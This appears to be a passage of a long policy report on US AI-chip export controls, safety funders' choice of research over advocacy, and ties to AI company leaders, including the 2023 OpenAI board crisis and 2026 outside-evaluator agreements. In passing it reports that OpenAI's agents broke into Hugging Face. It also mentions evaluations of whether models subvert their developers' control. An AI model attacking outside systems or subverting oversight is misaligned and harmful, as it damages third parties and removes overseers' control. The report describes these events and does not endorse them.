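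The larger retreat came in December 2025, when the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying for months. The H200 was better than any chip Nvidia had been free to sell in China since 2022.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved 879,868, according to *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

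None of these chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. Chinese regulators, rather than the American controls, may have held up the orders. In 2025 the regulators had told large companies to avoid Nvidia's weaker chips.

Khan and Flynn's similar policy of selling chips for commercial use while refusing the military depended on careful screening. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a New York Times investigation found that some approved buyers and server assemblers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review.

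### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent computing power. In October 2023 BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether this covered data centres abroad that sold computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system, might have narrowed this gap in the controls, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

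An interim rule released on 16 November 2026 closed most of the gap and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its calculations. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators already serving such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

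This limit is strict, because even at full theoretical speed, 750 of these chips would need more than four years to complete the 10²⁶ operations that Biden's executive order used as its threshold. The 75,000 H200s approved for Alibaba could do it in about 15 days. Within a year, the same department had approved sales of tens of thousands of chips and begun requiring a licence to rent hundreds of them.

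The new rule immediately led Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips, and led Samsung and TSMC to pause some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

### The defence bill

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. By late 2026 Nvidia was politically much weaker. Huang had resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of smuggling. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later, and members of both parties demanded tougher controls.

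On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was necessary agreed to attach three measures to the new defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. An earlier draft had made the ban permanent.
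- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism.
- The Match Act would further restrict chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the limits to foreign suppliers.

As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text or voted on the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the measures become law, a president will find them much harder to trade away than a Commerce Department rule. They have advanced because of scandal and distrust of China, and arguments about AI safety have contributed little.

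### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Smuggling is the hardest effect to measure. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In response to such concerns, Singleton (2025), a China specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argued that the grey market supplies only small, irregular lots without warranties, which are unsuitable for large-scale training. Even so, 140,000 chips in a year would be a large leak, and companies can use irregular lots to run models they have already trained.

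China is nonetheless short of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. CSIS calls this gap almost certainly America's largest single advantage, and thinks the first cluster of a million chips might have been built in China without export controls. The second claim is a guess, and American companies have also spent more.

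Chinese models have trailed American ones by less than the hardware gap would suggest. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025, illustrates the controls' timing more than their failure, though it is often cited as an example of the latter. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* reports that DeepSeek trained an earlier model on chips stockpiled before October 2022, and R1 on Nvidia H800s, which remained legal to sell to China until October 2023.

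The equipment controls have a mixed record. Khan and Flynn predicted that without EUV machines China could not get beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future. China reached that limit quickly with older imported machines, and in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7 nm processor. Khan's ten-year forecast about lithography runs until 2029. The broad cut-off that he and Flynn wanted never happened. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, up from the 15 per cent that Khan gave in 2019.

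### Did the controls sharpen the race?

Much of the field had hoped to make competition over AI less intense, but these controls were meant to hold China back as a rival. Khan warned in 2019 that export controls risked raising tensions and that China could retaliate in several ways. China retaliated in December 2024 by banning exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States the day after Washington announced new controls. Allen (2025), a CSIS researcher, told the Senate that both the Biden and Trump administrations had compared AI competition with the space race.

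Other critics say the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, made this argument about the H20 ban, and Huang blames the controls for Huawei's rise as a chipmaker. Khan and Flynn's footnote describes the same mechanism, in which customers who cannot import chips start buying them at home.

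Defenders reply that China had decided to become self-sufficient in chips long before the controls. By 2020 it planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years and aimed for independence by 2030. Singleton adds that selling China well-supported Nvidia systems would train Chinese engineers and speed up the replacement of American products, after which Beijing could shut the sellers out. This is a stronger reply to the complaint about self-sufficiency than to the one about racing, because a state can want its own chips without believing that its rival means to keep it permanently behind. Despite the hostility, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI.

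Another argument for the controls concerns safety: a country with a comfortable lead can slow down when its models become dangerous without falling behind. This depends on the leading country being willing to slow down, and Trump's dismissal of guardrails in September 2026 suggests that his administration was not.

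## Choosing research over public advocacy

Open Philanthropy funded CSET's work on chips but hardly any public campaigning. In late 2020 it listed 37 grants it had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Most went to universities, think tanks, consultancies and career advisers, and none went to a group that mainly lobbied Congress.

The foundation was willing to fund advocacy for goals it had come to think were good, such as wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system is safe, but it had few such goals. It couldn't decide, for instance, whether speeding up AI would help, by growing economies and making politics less zero-sum, or do harm, by leaving less time for safety work.

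### The case for waiting

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran these grants, explained his thinking further in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (Muehlhauser, 2021). He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced people in the field and found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They even disagreed about whether slower AI progress was safer. Because the field lacked "strategic clarity", he suggested that people spend years earning credibility that they could use in an "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions might come. He guessed that this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He expected the decision-makers to be technology and security officials, companies with enormous computing resources and perhaps a few chip firms, and did not mention voters.

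Waiting seemed low-risk at the time. Coefficient Giving recalls in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 it put the chance of AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution arriving by 2036 at 10 per cent or more. If most of the remaining probability lay after 2036, a few years' delay would do little harm, whereas a bad law might last for decades.

Two further fears, that early advocacy would lock in bad rules or make AI a partisan subject, appear more plainly in later accounts than in Muehlhauser's posts. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (Williams, 2025) describes them from the perspective of someone who worked for an advocacy group that funders had turned down. Williams accepts that a failed research project usually just wastes effort, while failed advocacy can do damage. Bad rules can last because Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average.

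The strategy's weakness was that it set no date or test for when to begin campaigning. Muehlhauser wrote that several people, himself included, had spent years on research meant to produce strategic clarity, and that it wasn't clear they had much more of it than before. By his account, the field was putting off campaigns until it reached agreement, and its research was not bringing that agreement closer.

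### What the field had ready in 2023

ChatGPT was released 16 months after Muehlhauser's second post. AI therefore drew political attention before the period he had told people to prepare for, and few of the tools for a public campaign existed.

The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers and aimed to persuade Congress to pass strong safety laws. None of the four had any political experience, according to Jason Green-Lowe, the lawyer who later ran it. The Center published its model law in April 2024, and Green-Lowe claimed a year later that no other organisation had matched it. If he is right, nobody in the field had a comprehensive bill to give a senator in spring 2023. Congress had little of its own. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal issued a one-page framework in September 2023 but never turned it into a published bill. Four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, took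 until December 2024 to turn a two-page framework into a bill, which dealt only with weapons of mass destruction.

Advocacy groups also had small public followings. Encode Justice, a youth group founded in 2020, had campaigned mainly on algorithmic bias, and PauseAI, a protest group, only began organising in spring 2023. The best-known group speaking publicly about catastrophic risk was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies.

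Muehlhauser changed his position quickly. In April 2023 he published a list of policies that he tentatively thought would improve the odds of a good outcome, including licences for developers of frontier models. The foundation now had goals to support, but building an organisation to lobby for them would take longer.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute acted first, with an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. The institute didn't need Open Philanthropy's approval. It had received four grants from the foundation between 2015 and 2018,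 but in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

No laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A promise to wait six months would apparently have required little change to OpenAI's plans, but the company did not make one. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in the month he signed.

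On 17 April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law replied to the letter with one of their own. They rejected its more alarmist passages but shared some of its concern and called for a world summit. But the institute had started its campaign before finishing its proposals. The letter named subjects for regulation, such as auditing and liability, and the institute published the policy brief explaining them three weeks after the letter.

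On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no specific proposals, which probably explains why people with so much to lose from regulation could sign it.

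Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and about a week later he announced an international summit. In September the president of the European Commission read the sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. British policy can be attributed at most partly to the statement, though, because Britain had announced its taskforce on advanced AI in April, and Sunak had met the same three company heads the week before they signed.

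Together, the two texts made extinction a respectable subject for politicians within about ten weeks, which years of research papers had not done. They relied on famous signatories and on a product millions of people had just tried. The same texts would probably have had little effect in 2020.

### Green-Lowe's case against the strategy

In 2025 Green-Lowe published seven posts under the title *An Activist View of AI Governance*, arguing that the field had far too many researchers and too few advocates. In his view, AI companies take dangerous risks because they keep most of the profit from an early release and bear little of the harm. He argued that the field already understood this problem, so fixing it would take a political victory rather than more papers.

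He estimated the imbalance by searching organisations' websites and LinkedIn for people working on AI governance in the United States. He sorted them by job title into researchers and advocates, and split the time of managers and support staff between the two groups. This gave him 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers, groups based in Britain and his own ten staff. Counting those ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He kept the list of names private but offered to show it to critics he trusted.

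Green-Lowe argued that research helps advocates do their work, so its value grows with the number of advocates who can use it and is very small when there are only a few.

Job titles are a poor way to separate researchers from advocates, since Jeff Alstott and the other RAND staff who worked on Biden's executive order would count as researchers. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional. The ratio of research to advocacy then stays close to three to one. But a former White House official with a finished draft is surely more than half as effective as a professional lobbyist.

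The spending figures are rougher. Williams guessed that direct advocacy receives about 2.5 per cent of spending on AI safety, or $20 million of $800 million a year. He was 90 per cent confident that the share was between 1 and 15 per cent.

*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (Green-Lowe, 2025) also tries to answer the worry that regulation might do harm. Green-Lowe estimated that his group's proposals would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. If they gave a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the benefit would be $1 trillion. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the proposals would reduce risk, which is the point in dispute. Muehlhauser worried that a policy might raise the risk of catastrophe, and an increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean a $1 trillion loss. Green-Lowe's better argument is that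 his proposals were mild. They mostly required a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a very expensive model, and it is hard to see how that would drive AI development to China.

His argument about time is stronger. He thought well-funded groups might need three years to build an effective mass movement. By that estimate, a movement ready for spring 2023 would have had to start in early 2020, the year Open Philanthropy explained why it was funding research instead.

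### The Center for AI Policy

The Center's record shows how much a small advocacy group could do. It did not reach ten staff until January 2025, and it had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. By May 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its changes to draft bills, according to Green-Lowe, who would not name them. None of those bills passed. The Center also wrote a model law that would have let a government office block the release of an AI model whose safety audit was inadequate, but no member of Congress is known to have introduced it.

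The Center for AI Policy raised money easily in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025, eight funders and donors, including Open Philanthropy, turned it down. By May it had $150,000 left and needed $1.6 million a year. In June it stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff.

Green-Lowe blamed the closure on funders who came mainly from research and undervalued politics. Williams partly agreed, but he had also heard from people who knew the funders that the Center's own mistakes were the main problem. It had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members in a disagreement over direction. Other advocacy groups survived, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, received large grants from Open Philanthropy, including money for its lobbying arm. So the closure is weak evidence that funders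 opposed all advocacy. Williams wrote that "we don't really know" whether the Center had achieved anything.

The Center had planned to keep up its contacts in Congress until a serious AI accident made legislation possible. It closed 13 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How the replies hold up

Defenders of the research-first strategy can point to later rules that used its results. Open Philanthropy funded work in 2020 on testing AI systems and gaining confidence in them. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Measuring models by their training computation was also familiar by then. The legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations came later, from RAND in June 2023, when Congress was already holding hearings. Earlier research had supplied the concepts, and a few people with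 access wrote the rule in weeks. Green-Lowe accepted that the early research was necessary but disagreed about when to stop prioritizing it.

Another defence is that campaigners without agreed proposals would have won weak laws or provoked a backlash. Leicht thought that the failure of California's safety bill in 2024 had left behind opponents who knew one another and which attacks worked. Green-Lowe replied that companies would oppose any serious bill whenever it came, so waiting would not have reduced the opposition. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the claim that campaigners would have won weak laws remains untested.

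There is more evidence on partisanship, and it doesn't support the insiders' approach. In the comments on Green-Lowe's post, one reader argued that safety advocates had created Republican hostility by taking technocratic proposals to the Biden administration. Green-Lowe largely agreed, and called going around Congress "particularly unhelpful". Another reader doubted that the hostility would last, and congressional Republicans were working on protection for AI whistleblowers that month. To the extent that AI safety became partisan in Washington, private advice to one administration contributed at least as much as public campaigning.

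Funders also couldn't freely move their research money into lobbying. American charities that accept tax-deductible gifts may spend only a limited share of their budgets on lobbying, and groups that lobby without that limit cannot offer donors the deduction. Williams estimated very roughly that such rules put 38 per cent of American giving out of reach for lobbying groups. These limits applied throughout the period, yet Open Philanthropy had funded a lobbying arm by 2025. The law made advocacy more expensive to support, but it doesn't explain why the foundation supported so little of it before 2023.

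### Industry money and public opinion

AI companies quickly built up their own lobbying. In federal filings, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Older technology companies had far more lobbyists. Green-Lowe counted 65 federal lobbyists for Meta in 2024, 90 for Alphabet and 126 for Amazon, compared with 18 for OpenAI, though most of these lobbyists would have been employed even without a debate on AI safety. The AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls and briefs officials, set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. By then, the industry was also financing political action committees with more than $100 million.

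OpenAI's lobbying spending in 2023 was about a sixth of the Center for AI Policy's later annual budget, though that budget also covered events and newsletters. An advocacy group of modest size could have matched OpenAI's lobbying spending that year, but by 2025 it would have needed more than ten times as much money.

Whether earlier campaigning could have changed public opinion is more doubtful. Americans were already cautious in 2018, when 82 per cent of respondents to a GovAI survey said that AI and robots needed careful management. The Pew Research Center has since asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited:

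| Survey date | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Almost all of the increase came in the eight months when people began using ChatGPT and the two public warnings appeared. The survey cannot separate their effects. But the figure did not rise over the next two years, even as advocacy groups multiplied, which suggests that events caused most of the earlier increase.

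Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI regulation, argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that society tends to regulate new technologies too heavily and would respond strongly to AI without any push from safety advocates. The public did become worried with little prompting, but by October 2026, more than three years later, Congress had still passed no safety law for frontier models.

Earlier campaigning would probably have helped mainly by organising people who were already uneasy about AI to push for laws. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, argues that safety advocates raised the alarm before they had a broad coalition to turn fear and anger into political action. A funder in 2020 could have started building such a coalition without first deciding whether faster or slower AI progress was safer, because a membership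 organisation can decide later which bills to support.

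## Relationships with the leaders of AI companies

In 2017 only a handful of people ran the organisations trying to build human-level AI, whereas passing a law takes a majority of legislators. Funders and safety researchers wanted to get to know those few leaders early and earn their trust, so that when one of them faced a dangerous decision, they would already take the danger seriously.

Some of the introductions had already taken place by then. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, where people who feared advanced AI met people who were building it. The participants produced an open letter on safety research, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, both attended a second conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Participants there agreed on 23 principles, including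 that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Between the two conferences, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because Musk, who had accepted the safety researchers' warning, did not trust Google, DeepMind's owner, with the technology.

Outsiders can use a relationship with a company to persuade its leader, to get a seat on its board, or to fill its staff with people who care about safety. These approaches need separate grades because a company can have a sympathetic leader but a powerless board, or worried staff whom its leaders ignore.

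### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI and much less from the money (Open Philanthropy 2017, *OpenAI general support*). Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

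OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation replied with this larger proposal. It reasoned that very few organisations were trying to build transformative AI and were also advancing the field and employing top researchers, and it named OpenAI and DeepMind. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on risk. That was a good forecast, and most people outside the field would not have made it in 2017.

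OpenAI and the foundation were already close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed all this. These ties make it harder to judge what the board seat achieved, since Karnofsky could have argued for alignment research without it.

When Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Karnofsky was one of only four listed directors. The foundation had promised to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but it published no detailed answer. A reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an online forum discussion, credits Karnofsky with "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to think about them, but adds that influence on a board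 is hard to prove. He was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI took its first $1 billion from Microsoft, a partnership that later weakened the board more than anything else did.

Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner of CSET, his former colleague, joined the board the same year.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

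By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley had both advised GovAI. The board governed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor.

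On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman on a video call. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

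On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that Altman's dismissal was not a response to wrongdoing or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. That night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

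By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Sutskever signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. A few days later OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

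The directors had never published their evidence, and it came out slowly. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and had several times given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Murati.

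The directors' legal power to dismiss the chief executive did not give them the control they had assumed, because OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who could resign, and in computers that belonged to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. According to the law firm's review, the directors did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and that inexperienced directors had rushed the process.

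A better-prepared board might have done better by securing Murati's support and explaining its decision on the first day. Still, the preparation, opening and influence links all held, and the decision lasted less than five days. The case is a weaker test of whether directors can stop a dangerous project, because the board's stated concern was candour. But a director who wanted to halt a training run would depend on the same researchers, and would probably have to overrule the chief executive on the subject he knew best.

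### Safety-minded staff

OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023, which suggests that influence over staff matters more than a board seat. Safety-minded people had been joining OpenAI since it started. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, then its vice-president of research, left with his sister and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. Staff worried about safety thus gained full control of one leading company but had less influence at OpenAI.

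Those who stayed at OpenAI seemed to make progress for a time. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left that October, and the company closed his team too.

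In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter asking for the right to criticise their companies over risks. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking publicly. The Hill reported that six of them signed anonymously.

The next letter drew far more names. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Of these, 867 signed by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list made that day by a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers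 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon. By early October it was 1,386, according to a post by Jasmine Wang of OpenAI reproduced in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier companies.

The growth from 13 names to 1,386 overstates the change, because the later letter was much easier to sign. The 2024 signatories had criticised their employers. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. The letter asked for tools to slow AI down in case that became necessary, but it did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The 2026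 signatories also made no threats, whereas OpenAI's employees had won in 2023 because nearly all of them threatened to leave for another employer with plenty of computers.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that managers told him, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI gave no specifics, so nobody outside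 the company can tell who is right.

The three researchers' work is among the better evidence for the staffing mechanism. Outside investigators of a company's AI systems need someone inside who knows where the records are, and the public learned from METR's report how many agents had taken part in the attack. Staff have therefore affected what outsiders learn about OpenAI. There is much less evidence that they have changed what it builds, and most of those who tried hardest to change it have left.

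### Amodei's essay and Altman's pledge

The best case for persuasion dates from 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
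- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his three-step plan to pace AI development, whether or not anyone else followed. Sam Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He added that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

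The strategists of 2017 had hoped for something like this, but long friendship with safety researchers explains little of its timing. Amodei said he wrote when he did because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He was also advising Open Philanthropy by early 2017, so nobody had needed to persuade him to take AI risk seriously. Altman's case is harder to interpret. His record is a reason for caution, because he signed the statement on extinction in May 2023 and then continued to build larger models.

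The pledges were specific enough to check. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives METR's terms at Anthropic. The fullest public terms at OpenAI are Apollo's, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's role there.

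| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Four questions about whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not approved; no internal Slack messages |
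| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings; METR may dispute redactions in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

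In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. She asked what kind of employee has no access to the company's messages and may speak only to approved colleagues. OpenAI responded in the same article that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord it had signed in September and did not mention Altman's pledge.

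By December, Anthropic had largely done what Amodei promised, at least with METR. Its agreement with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was much narrower and required Anthropic's approval before publication. OpenAI had opened more of its systems to outsiders than before, but had not given them the access Altman had described. Both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

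Even OpenAI's partial compliance is hard to attribute to persuasion alone. The accord also called for outside assessment, and California sued OpenAI over its safety record the same week OpenAI announced the programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under that pressure, OpenAI might have invited evaluators in even if its chief executive had never met Amodei.

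Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing but cannot slow it down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to do that, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Whether the relationships sped up the race

Befriending AI companies could also make them stronger. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the $30 million from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else from the deal, which he thought was the foundation's public approval of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

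He may have underrated the importance of the grant money. OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but the company said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of OpenAI's donations. But according to the forum reply about the board seat, OpenAI did not depend on the grant to come into existence, and Altman's attitude was "no worries if not". Both points can be true, since OpenAI already existed in 2017. Microsoft's billions soon made the grant financially unimportant.

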